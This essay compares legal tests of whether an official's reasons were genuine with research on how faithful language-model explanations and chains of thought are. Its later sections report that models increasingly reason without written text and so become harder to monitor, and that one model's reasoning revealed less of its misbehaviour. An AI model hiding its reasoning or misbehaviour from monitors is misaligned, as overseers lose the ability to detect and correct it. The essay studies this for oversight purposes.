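# Legal tests for genuine reasons and the faithfulness of AI explanations

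## What courts ask of a reason and what makes an explanation faithful

Public officials who refuse a licence, a benefit or a permit usually have to give reasons, and the person refused can often ask a court to decide whether those reasons produced the decision or were made up afterwards to defend it. Administrative law, the branch of law that governs public authorities, has several tests for telling the two apart. The same question now arises about language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. They write fluent justifications for their answers, but experiments show that these often omit something that changed the answer. Computer scientists call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what produced the output.

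### One refusal, three accounts

In 2014 Alberto Ardila Olivares, a Venezuelan pilot, applied to a flight school in France to train to fly large aircraft registered in the United States. Foreign pilots need clearance for this training from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and TSA refused him clearance. He challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which described these facts in its ruling, *Alberto Ignacio Ardila Olivares v. Transportation Security Administration* (2016).

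TSA emailed Olivares its refusal on 5 November 2014. The only ground it gave was that it was "unable to determine that you do not pose a threat" to aviation or national security. The statute bars training for foreigners whom TSA determines to present such a risk, so the email did little more than restate the legal test, and Olivares learned nothing from it about his own case. The email also reversed the test, because TSA had only failed to rule out a threat, which is a weaker finding than determining that he posed one.

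Several events led to the refusal. Olivares had pleaded guilty in 2007 to a drug-trafficking conspiracy, and the US had deported him in 2010. TSA knew of the conviction when it approved a similar application from him a few years earlier. Then in 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, criticised TSA's checks on foreign flight students, and TSA began to look more closely at applicants who could not lawfully enter the country. In Olivares's case it found suspected firearms trafficking in Aruba in 1998 and a local address in Massachusetts. Andrea Vara, who ran the programme, weighed the file and refused the application. Without the audit, TSA might well have approved him again.

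Vara gave the justification in a sworn declaration in March 2015, after Olivares had gone to court. Vara wrote that the conviction and the smuggling evidence together showed a willingness to use aircraft for crime, and that Olivares might use his training to help a criminal enterprise. The justification leaves out the audit because an auditor's complaint about TSA doesn't make anyone a danger to aviation.

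*Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) draws a general distinction between an explanation, which identifies the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the decision right. In its example, a company explains layoffs by saying that it no longer needs the employees, and justifies them by pointing to a recession that has cut demand. The two are easy to confuse, since the recession is presumably a cause of the layoffs as well as a defence of them. In her declaration, Vara likewise argues that refusal was right and claims that she acted on the grounds she gives, and the first claim could be true even if the second is false.

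*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind an output, from plausibility, or how convincing people find it. An official who refused a pilot because she disliked his nationality, and only then found the Aruba file, could sign a declaration identical to Vara's. It would be just as plausible and just as good a justification, but it would be unfaithful, and no reader could tell from the text alone.

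The court accepted Vara's account because internal documents from the time of the decision supported it, and because Olivares did not dispute her honesty or authority. Olivares lost, although the court agreed with him that the email had broken the law, which requires a brief statement of the grounds for a denial.

### The legal machinery

TSA is an agency, a government body that makes rules or decides individual cases under powers given by statute. Many agency decisions are discretionary, meaning that the law allows more than one outcome, but the agency must still explain them. In the D.C. Circuit's *Roelofs v. Secretary of the Air Force* (1980), two Air Force boards had declined to grant an honourable discharge to an airman with a drug conviction, and neither had explained why. The court held that the duty to state grounds applies to favours as well as entitlements.

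In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency acted lawfully, usually without deciding the matter afresh. People in the United States mainly seek review under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which generally lets them sue over a final agency decision that has harmed them. The judges in Olivares's case did not ask whether they would have cleared him to fly, and they deferred heavily to TSA on questions of security risk. If an agency's reasons are missing or inadequate, the court usually remands the decision, which means returning it to the agency for further consideration. The agency may then reach the same result with better reasons.

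The court works from the record, which consists of the documents and evidence that the decision-maker considered, directly or indirectly, when deciding. The U.S. Code (2011) refers to the "whole record", but it can be hard to determine what counts as "considered". For rulemaking, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, has recommended that a document generally be included if someone with substantive responsibility reviewed it to judge its possible significance, even if that person disagreed with it. A paper that staff merely came across in a file drawer need not be included. A record built this way is good evidence of what the decision-makers had available to them, but much weaker evidence of which item influenced their decision.

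Courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), an agency fails this standard if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. The review is narrow and covers only the grounds that the agency itself invoked (the Chenery rule). Of these four failings, only the first directly concerns what caused the decision, while the others concern how well it was justified. Even for the first, a court commonly has to start from what the agency wrote.

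### How a language model comes to give a reason

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token may be a whole word or a piece of one. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program selects one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The computation is arithmetic on very large arrays of numbers, and none of it is in words.

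A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and tells the model to think step by step. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm. Each word the model writes becomes input for the words that follow, so the 13 can help to produce the 30, and writing out steps often improves performance. But the steps may also play no part in producing the answer, because a model that had already reached 30 by another route could write the same lines.

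Suppose instead that the user asks only for the perimeter, gets 30, and then asks the model how it got there. The reply is an after-the-fact explanation, which is an account of an output given after the output exists, by the same model or by a separate method. Because it came later, it cannot have contributed to the answer. The model generates it like any other text, by predicting which words would suitably follow. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a variant in which a separate component is trained on examples of written explanations and then generates explanations for another model's decisions. Such a component learns what explanations look like, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the ones it generates are faithful.

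Feature attribution is a method, usually applied after the fact, that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a model's output. For a model that scored pilots' applications, the largest number might go to the drug conviction, a smaller one to the Aruba file and almost nothing to the Massachusetts address. Readers are less easily charmed by numbers than by written explanations, but someone still has to decide what the numbers mean.

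### Measuring faithfulness

That last point turns out to be awkward. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare measures that researchers already use. Write s(x) for the strength of the model's support for refusal, given the application x, and R for the features that the explanation names. Two of the measures are:

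- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed), where higher is more faithful;
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), where lower is more faithful.

A crude model might score an application 1 for refusal if it contains a drug conviction or a smuggling record, and 0 otherwise. Olivares's file contains both, but the explanation names only the conviction. If everything except the conviction is deleted, the score stays at 1, so sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. If only the conviction is deleted, the smuggling record keeps the score at 1, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which is the worst result this model allows. "Because of the conviction" is therefore true only if it means that the conviction was enough for refusal, not that the refusal depended on it.

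Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that people have specified incompletely, and that an explanation's purpose has to determine what it claims. This seems right, and the law can contribute here because legal duties to give reasons have particular purposes.

For chains of thought Barez and colleagues propose four conditions:

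1. The steps must be causally relevant: if a step could be replaced by its opposite without changing the answer, it was idle.
2. The answer must causally depend on the reasoning. If someone slips a false hint into the triangle problem (that the three sides add up to 32), and the model copies 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint, the steps on display are not the fundamental reasons for the answer.
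3. The reasoning must be complete, in that it discloses every critical cause.
4. The reasoning must be sound by the standards of the field, whether those are logical or legal.

The fourth condition, soundness, is hard to reconcile with the other three. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, yet they call all four conditions jointly necessary. Soundness concerns whether a reason justifies a decision. An official who writes "I refused him because I dislike Venezuelans" has given an unsound reason but quite possibly a faithful one, and courts would much rather have that sentence than a more polished reason given in its place.

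Critics have objected to the demand that explanations be complete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) treats a written explanation as a compressed version of the underlying process, which cannot be expected to include every influence. On this view, a chain of thought may contain enough for an outsider to predict the answer and still leave out a cue in the question that affected it, and some of what researchers have counted as unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. The objection is stronger against a demand for a full transcript than against the demand Barez and colleagues make, which is only for the critical causes. The law similarly requires only a brief statement from an agency, but a statement that left out the decisive ground would be a poor one.

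Careful reading cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness indirectly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and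 that the results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness graded by degree, for particular tasks or inputs, because every method would fail a strict pass-or-fail standard.

Many researchers still take a model's chain of thought at face value. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% built their methods or safety arguments on the assumption that it reveals the model's reasoning. This figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she believes is the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give her.

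### What the reasons are for

How much harm a false reason does depends on its purpose, because the purposes of giving reasons depend on truth to very different degrees. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four such purposes in law: better decisions, due process (the chance to be heard and to challenge), respect for human agency, and the authority of the decision-making system, including its accountability and legitimacy.

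Improving decisions is the purpose of reason-giving that depends least on faithful reasons. Officials who must write out their reasons tend to decide more slowly, and sometimes they find that they cannot justify the outcome they favoured. In *Roelofs*, the D.C. Circuit valued the duty to give reasons partly because it reduces the influence of unconscious preference and prejudice. If an official starts with a hunch and then finds proper grounds for it while writing, the written reasons do not fully explain how the official reached the decision, but writing them still improved it. This benefit arises only if the reasons are written before the decision is final, when writing them could still change the outcome.

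Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that giving reasons improves decisions because human decision-makers care about their reputation and the approval of colleagues, so this benefit largely disappears with a machine. Their argument is convincing for a scoring model with an explanation added at the end. It seems too hasty for a chain of thought, where the steps come before the answer and can improve it without any concern for reputation, provided that the answer depends on them.

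It matters much more in review and appeal that the stated reason is the real one. On 27 October, before the final refusal, TSA emailed Olivares to cancel his request, citing his immigration status and a plan to train at a school in the United States. He replied at once that the school was in France, and TSA went back to his file. He could correct the agency's mistake because the email gave its real reason. Had the reason been invented, he would have been rebutting a point that had not affected the decision. The final email gave him nothing to rebut. Judges also need the real reason when they try to retrace how an agency reached its decision, although they sometimes uphold a decision on a sound justification without pressing the agency on whether that was its actual reason.

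Accountability also requires true reasons, because an official who can substitute a permitted reason for a forbidden one never has to answer for the forbidden one. But even an insincere reason provides some accountability, because a reason applies to more than the case it decides. An official who refuses one pilot for smuggling in effect commits herself to refusing the next pilot with the same record, and colleagues and courts can hold her to that whatever her motives were. A language model that writes the same reason commits no one, unless the agency using it chooses to enforce the rule in later cases.

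Respect for the person is harder to assess. Giving reasons treats people as able to weigh a decision and argue with it. A false reason abuses that ability, arguably more than giving no reason does. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine's explanation can show respect even when it is accurate. Whether they are right depends largely on whether the respect must come from whatever composed the explanation or can come from the agency that takes responsibility for it.

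Legitimacy is the one purpose of giving reasons for which plausibility is enough, because people more readily accept decisions that come with convincing reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that AI explanations serve this purpose very well and the other purposes badly. They consider this combination dangerous because it can lead people to trust a system without good reason.

Courts cannot observe an official's reasons directly, so they infer them from evidence such as when the reasons appeared, how well they fit the record, how the agency treated similar cases and who wrote the text. These inferences assume that human officials remember roughly why they acted, that inventing and maintaining a coherent false story takes effort, and that people hesitate to sign what they may have to defend under oath. An AI model can produce a coherent story for either outcome in seconds and will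 never testify under threat of perjury. When a model has written the reasons, each legal test still provides evidence of something, but that may be what caused the output, how good a justification is available, or only how well the model writes, and it may differ from test to test.

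## The timing rule: reasons must be those given when the decision was made

TSA refused Olivares in November 2014, and Andrea Vara signed the declaration justifying the refusal four months later, when he was already in court. American courts are normally suspicious of reasons given so late. Under the Chenery rule, an agency's discretionary decision fails if the grounds the agency relied on at the time are inadequate, even if its lawyers have since thought of better ones. The rule is named after a dispute over utility shares that the Supreme Court heard twice in the 1940s, with different outcomes.

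### The Chenery shares

Federal Water Service Corporation was a holding company with water, gas and electricity subsidiaries in thirteen states. In 1937 its managers filed a reorganisation plan, which needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the securities regulator. To approve it, the SEC had to find the plan fair and equitable, and not detrimental to investors or the public. Three plans failed. While the SEC was considering these and a fourth, C. T. Chenery and other managers bought 12,407 of the company's 159,269 preferred shares on the open market for about $328,000. The fourth plan would have converted those shares into new stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The managers admitted that they had bought the shares to protect their own interests in the company.

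The SEC approved the plan only after an amendment that gave other preferred shareholders new stock but required the managers to give up their recent purchases for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The SEC conceded that the managers had dealt honestly, openly and at a fair price. Its stated reason was that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way, and that it was only applying the courts' principles.

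In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that courts had established no such prohibition. Directors may buy and sell their company's shares, and being a director does not by itself make this wrong. By then the SEC had a better argument, that managers largely control the timing and course of a reorganisation and that it knew from long experience what this could lead to. Frankfurter accepted that the SEC could have acted on considerations like these. But it had not done so, and the Court would judge its action by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

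Appeal courts are much more forgiving towards lower courts than towards agencies. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong legal reason, the appeal court supplies the right reason and upholds the judgment, since sending the case back would be wasteful. Frankfurter justified the difference by saying that an appeal court can supply only reasons it has the authority to give. It cannot find a fact that only a jury may find or make a policy judgment that Congress has left to an agency. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, points out that the Court also upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, so agencies get stricter treatment than legislators or judges.

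Justice Hugo Black, joined by two colleagues, dissented. He thought the SEC's reasons were already clear enough and found it hard to imagine how "more words or different words" would make them clearer.

After the remand, the reorganised company asked the SEC to let the managers have the new stock after all. In February 1945 the SEC refused, giving a longer and different explanation based on the statute and its own experience. It reasoned that managers in a reorganisation control the subsidiaries' accounts and dividends, draft and amend the plan, and can find out early what the SEC thinks of it. If they are also buying shares, they have the temptation and the opportunity to encourage the public to sell cheaply. Investors could suffer even if nobody meant any harm, and it would be practically impossible to prove afterwards that they had not.

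An appeal court struck this order down too, but in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it. Justice Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent four years earlier, wrote the Court's opinion, and Frankfurter was among the dissenters. Murphy explained that the earlier ruling had rejected the SEC's reasons but left the question open. When the case returned to the SEC, it was "bound to deal with the problem afresh", and its earlier legal mistake did not entitle the managers to a favourable answer.

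Justice Robert Jackson's dissent is much angrier. The order was the same, nobody had added evidence to the record, and Congress had not changed the law. He wrote that the majority was deferring to the SEC's accumulated experience "in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted". He thought this made judicial review "a hopeless formality".

Jackson had a point, at least if the purpose of the rule is to find out why an agency acted. The argument that won in 1947 was much the same as the one the Court had refused to consider in 1943. The commissioners may well have worried about the managers' conflict of interest from the start, and cited court precedents because these looked safer. The justices did not ask about this in either case. The difference in 1947 was that the commissioners themselves had adopted the argument, in a decision they could have made the other way. So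 the timing rule determines which reasons a court examines, but it does not establish that the agency acted on them. It also gives a losing agency a second chance to justify the result it wanted, which is one reason the rule still has critics.

### Elaborating a reason and replacing it

The Supreme Court restated the rule in *Burlington Truck Lines* in 1962, when it rejected a post hoc rationalisation from an agency's lawyers. A post hoc rationalisation is a reason that played no part in a decision and is offered only afterwards.

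A court has an obvious reason to distrust a lawyer who is defending somebody else's decision. *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) is a harder case because the late reasons came from the department itself. The Trump administration had ended Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a policy that protected from deportation many people who had come to the country as children. In its original memorandum, the department claimed that the law left it no choice. In a later one, it added reasons of immigration policy.

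An agency whose explanation has failed can do one of two things. It can elaborate the reasons it originally gave, in which case the old decision stands or falls on a fuller account of the old reasons. Or it can decide afresh, as the SEC did in 1945. Then it may rely on any lawful reasons, including new ones, but it has to take a new decision and follow whatever procedure that requires. The department had stood by its original decision and had not made another. Its later memorandum could therefore count only as an elaboration, and the policy reasons elaborated nothing, because the original memorandum did not contain them. The Court disregarded them. That left the claim that the law compelled the result, which was not enough to save the decision. The department remained free to end DACA for the very reasons it had given too late, provided that it started again. (If the law really had compelled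 the result, there would have been nothing to reconsider, and the timing rule has much less force in such cases.)

Black would presumably have called this a demand for more words. Eidelson, in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, offers a better defence of it. On the traditional view, courts check that agencies act lawfully and sensibly, while voters and Congress separately hold an administration accountable for unpopular choices. Eidelson argues that the majority in *Regents* used judicial review to make the political check work. An administration that says the law required its decision avoids blame for choosing it. If it could then give its policy reasons in the middle of a lawsuit, the public could not, as the majority put it, "respond fully and in a timely manner".

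Eidelson had represented some of the people who challenged the decision, and he concedes that some objections to this use of judicial review have force. But his reading explains, as a concern with sincerity cannot, why the Court refused to consider the policy reasons even though they may have been genuine, possibly more so than the claim about the law. On his reading, an administration has to take responsibility for its reasons when it acts.

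English courts apply a similar rule. Under *Ermakov*, a 1996 case, a public authority may use later evidence to clarify the reasons it gave but not to replace them. An official who refused a pilot "because of his criminal record" could presumably tell the court which conviction she meant, but she could not say that the real reason was his address.

Vara's declaration is hard to place on either side of this line, because TSA's email contained hardly any reasoning for her to clarify. The court accepted it because of the internal documents. A reason the agency states late can therefore still satisfy the timing rule if something written at the time of the decision shows that the agency already had that reason.

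### Why the date of a reason is evidence

A person who explains a decision before it is challenged cannot tailor her explanation to objections she does not yet know. Once a claim is brought, she or her lawyer can choose whichever reason best answers the objections. The SEC's lawyers turned to the managers' strategic position when the argument from court precedent was already likely to fail.

Giving reasons at the time of the decision also places a burden on those who give them. The reasons constrain the agency in later cases, and the person refused can respond to them while the decision is still open, as Olivares did about his flight school. If a reason is unpopular, the official and her superiors have to face that unpopularity from the first day, which Eidelson thinks is the burden the Court wanted to impose.

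The timing rule does not stop an official from lying when she makes the decision. If she wants to refuse a pilot because of his nationality, she can write "criminal record" that day as easily as a year later. The rule is still useful because most officials presumably do not plan their deceptions so far ahead. It excludes reasons invented when someone has to defend the decision, which is the easiest time to invent them.

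### Before and after a model's answer

Suppose that an agency gives Olivares's file to a language model, which answers "refuse", and an official then asks the model why. The reply fails the timing rule because it is an after-the-fact explanation. Vara could at least point to documents from the time of the decision, but here no earlier text shows that the reason was already present. Officials gave ChatGPT one prompt that asked for the answer first and the explanation second, an order that guarantees an after-the-fact explanation.

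A chain of thought passes the timing rule trivially, because the format puts the reasoning before the answer. Every answer produced this way has earlier reasons attached, whether or not those reasons influenced it. Most of what makes early reasons informative about people is also missing, since stating reasons early carries no risk for a model. The one remaining advantage is that a chain of thought written before any challenge cannot have been tailored to the challenger's objections, unless somebody put the likely objections in the prompt.

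In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Ping argues that the Administrative Procedure Act requires a government model to do at least three things relatively well. It must make decisions that fit the evidence, explain them in enough detail for a person or another model to reproduce the result, at least in theory, and give explanations that are faithful to the reasoning it actually followed. Ping derives the last requirement from *Chenery*, reasoning that because agencies generally may not defend themselves with retrospective justifications, their models should ideally be able to describe the actual steps from input to output.

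This standard is stricter for models than the one *Chenery* set for people. Frankfurter looked for the SEC's grounds in its published opinion and did not inquire into what the commissioners had thought. As courts apply the rule, an agency could arguably satisfy it by adopting the model's text as its own statement of grounds before the decision became final. Ping's stricter requirement is still a sensible fix, because timing gives a court some indirect evidence that a person's reason was genuine but very little that a model's was, so something else has to take its place.

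Ping does not think chains of thought can do this yet. Early studies on simple arithmetic and logic found that prompting a model to reason in steps improved its accuracy. Later studies found confirmation bias, and models whose reasoning started out correct but changed just before the answer. In such cases, every step comes before the answer, but the steps do not support it. Written steps can also make fabrications harder to detect, because they raise the model's confidence at each stage and some detection methods depend on measuring that confidence. Reproducibility would not settle the matter either, because a second model could follow the written steps to the same refusal even if the original model had reached it another way.

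### Editing the reasoning to see whether the answer moves

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the text before it by editing that text and letting the model continue. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting errors and paraphrasing it. Those models are long out of date, but the logic of the experiments still holds. For example, a model might write that Olivares pleaded guilty to a drug-trafficking conspiracy in 2007, that investigators also suspected him of trafficking firearms in Aruba, and that together these suggest he would use aircraft for crime, before answering "refuse".

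In a truncation test, the experimenter deletes everything after the guilty plea and makes the model answer immediately. If it still answers "refuse", the later sentences were not needed for that answer. They may not have given a real reason for it, or they may have faithfully described a further ground that made no difference because the conviction was enough by itself.

To insert an error, the experimenter changes the guilty plea to an acquittal. If the model relied on that sentence, it should now lean towards approval. If it refuses anyway, the sentence may not have affected its decision. But the original file is still part of the input, so the model may instead have reasoned well by going back to the true fact, and failed only to report the correction.

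Paraphrasing a model's written reasoning changes the words but keeps the meaning. If the answer changes, the model was responding to something in the wording that an ordinary reader would not have taken from it, so the written reasons are not quite the ones that produced the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because it is what one would expect whether the model used the meaning of the text or ignored the text entirely. It is informative only when combined with tests that truncate the reasoning or insert errors into it.

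A court cannot test an official this way. It cannot, for example, take Vara back to November 2014, remove half her reasoning and see whether she still refuses. With a model, an agency could run the experiments on the decision under challenge, provided it had kept the file, the full text of the reasoning and access to the same version of the model. Good results would show that the answer depended on the text, which timing alone cannot show, but not that the text disclosed everything else the answer depended on.

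The full text of a model's reasoning may be hard to get. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave users only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offered either the full text or a model-written summary. Some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. A summary is no use for these experiments, because editing it would not change anything the model relied on when it answered. The timing rule is also awkward to apply to a summary, which is written afterwards but describes reasoning the model wrote before it answered.

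### How much a model can leave unwritten

The order of writing arguably matters more than this. A model does a limited amount of arithmetic before it writes each token. If a problem needs a longer series of steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model therefore has to write out real reasoning on hard tasks. If they are right, a court could give a chain of thought more weight when the decision was harder.

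But models can do more and more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without written working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take that student about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates, but the gap is large enough to remain even if they are off by a good deal.

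Other evidence suggests the same. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from tests on unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's evaluations found that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

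OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects the growth in unwritten reasoning to the basic training in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts by its perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. Lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes to a model's architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects more evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. Since developers want better predictions anyway, visible reasoning can shrink without anyone intending it.

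Text-based reasoning could also disappear. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews and describes such reasoning as a feature that today's systems happen to have. Some designs, called latent reasoning architectures, would let a model do all its reasoning in its internal numbers. The experts disagreed about whether these designs will become standard. If they do, there will be no text from the time of the decision to apply the timing rule to.

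The argument from difficulty may no longer hold for many administrative decisions. This is partly a guess, because results measured in minutes of competition maths don't translate well to legal judgement. But weighing a conviction, a suspicion and an address against a statutory test doesn't seem to require a long chain of dependent calculations. A disability claim with a thousand pages of medical records may be different, because a model might need to take notes. With a file as short as Olivares's, a court would have little reason to assume that the model had to write down its real reasoning.

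Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, it may leave out the part that matters to a court. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) replaces the division between necessary and unnecessary chains of thought with several levels of necessity. It also distinguishes what steps a model took from why it gave its answer. A model might have to write out the dates of six convictions to work out which still count, but it would not have to write that the applicant's nationality was the deciding factor, because nationality doesn't need to be worked out.

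Developers may be able to make chains of thought more monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output. This improved monitorability in every model tested whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, for instance because training had compressed them. In models without such damage, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. These results are encouraging, but reasoning can be informative about an answer without having caused it. For example, a chain of thought that opened with "I am going to refuse" would predict a refusal perfectly without giving any reason for it.

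Safety researchers can often accept that. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading chains of thought has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour in today's reasoning models. A single telltale phrase may be enough to reveal it. But a pilot who wants to contest a refusal needs to know the ground for it.

### Asking the model again

If a court remands a decision because the reasons given were inadequate, an agency that had used a model might ask it for a fuller explanation. Under *Regents*, the agency would have to say whether it was elaborating on its original reasons or making a new decision.

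If the question goes back to Vara, who weighed the file, she can try to recall what happened, though her memory may be imperfect. A model has no such memory to draw on. If the official continues the old conversation, the model receives the file, the answer "refuse" and the new question, and writes another after-the-fact explanation. If the original chain of thought is still in the conversation, the model can expand on it, but so could any competent reader, including a different model. The result is new reasoning about the file with the conclusion fixed in advance, which is close to what the SEC's lawyers offered in 1943.

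The official could instead open a new conversation and supply only the file. The model would then actually decide again, which is the equivalent of dealing with the problem afresh. It may give different reasons or even reach a different answer, because the program selects tokens according to probabilities and the developer may have replaced the model with a newer version in the meantime. This is proper if the agency presents it as a new decision and is prepared to accept either outcome. But the new run provides little evidence about the old decision. If it cites the conviction, that suggests how the model tends to treat such files without establishing what produced the refusal that Olivares is challenging.

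Jackson's complaint about recast rationales is much more serious when applied to AI models. The SEC took two years to reach its old result on new grounds, and the commissioners had to defend those grounds as their own. A model can reconsider a file fifty times in a morning. In each run the reasons come before the answer, so every run satisfies the timing rule. An agency determined to refuse Olivares could keep the run that refused him most persuasively and delete the others. The surviving text would be accurately dated, and a court could detect the selection only if the record included all fifty runs. Since the record is supposed to contain what the decision-maker considered, an official who read the runs and chose between them would struggle to justify leaving out the discarded ones.

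## The fit between reasons and evidence, and when a sound justification is enough

An agency that gives its reasons on time can still lose in court if those reasons do not fit the evidence. The leading American case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983), was about seatbelts. In his opinion for the Supreme Court, Justice Byron White listed four failings that courts still use to identify an arbitrary decision.

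### The seatbelt case

From 1967 the US government required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, turned to airbags and to automatic belts attached to the car door, because both protect people without their having to buckle up. In 1977 the Secretary of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit one or the other, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. It estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

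In 1981, after a change of president, NHTSA withdrew the requirement. By then, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and people could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off for good. NHTSA concluded that it could not reliably predict a rise in belt use of even five percentage points. The requirement would cost about $1 billion. Insurers sued, and an appeal court put the rise needed to justify that cost at 13 points.

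White required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", which NHTSA's decision lacked. If drivers would detach the belts that carmakers had chosen, NHTSA had a reason to stop carmakers from choosing those belts, but not to give up on airbags, which it still considered effective. As White wrote, "Not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option." Lawyers defending the decision suggested reasons for rejecting that option, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but under the Chenery rule these came too late. All nine justices agreed on this point.

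The justices split five to four over the belts. NHTSA had surveys in which drivers used manual belts 34% of the time and automatic ones 84% of the time in one model of car, and 31% and 70% in another. It discounted these results because the buyers were not typical and the cars had interlocks, devices that stop a car from starting until the belts are fastened (although the second model had none). The majority left that judgement to NHTSA but objected that it had overlooked inertia. A forgetful driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt goes on working until somebody detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, so there was reason to expect automatic belts to increase use. NHTSA had also failed to consider separately a belt that could not be detached but let out enough slack for people to climb free, although it had approved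 such a belt for General Motors in 1978.

NHTSA failed to consider an important aspect of the problem when it said nothing about airbags. If it had claimed that airbags did not work, it would have failed on a different ground, because its own findings contradicted that claim. If it had withdrawn the requirement to please a campaign donor, it would have relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider. A claim that people are safer without belts would presumably have been too implausible to pass as expertise.

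### Good reasons and real ones

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on the belts, said that NHTSA's change of view seemed "related to the election of a new President", and he thought this a perfectly reasonable basis for reweighing the costs and benefits. The majority did not need to decide whether he was right. It sent the matter back to NHTSA, which was free to write a proper analysis of airbags and undetachable belts and then withdraw the requirement again, without anyone having to establish why it wanted to.

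So the fit test measures how good a justification is. An official who wanted only to do the carmakers a favour could have passed it by commissioning a thorough analysis that happened to support withdrawal. And the officials who lost may have believed what they wrote about detachable belts. A poor fit raises some suspicion that the stated reason is not the real one, but carelessness also produces a poor fit and is probably the more common cause.

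The fit test is least informative about motives when the evidence supports more than one outcome, which is common in discretionary decisions. TSA approved Olivares once before it refused him, and a competent official could have written a respectable letter for either decision. If a letter passes the test, the file supports a respectable argument for that outcome, but it may also support one for the opposite outcome.

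### When reasons cost almost nothing

Until recently, the effort of writing reasons gave courts weak evidence that somebody had thought about the decision, since an official acting on a whim might not have bothered. Shapiro and Murphy (2016), in *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*, describe explanations that fill hundreds of pages of the government's official journal, and important rules that take many years to complete.

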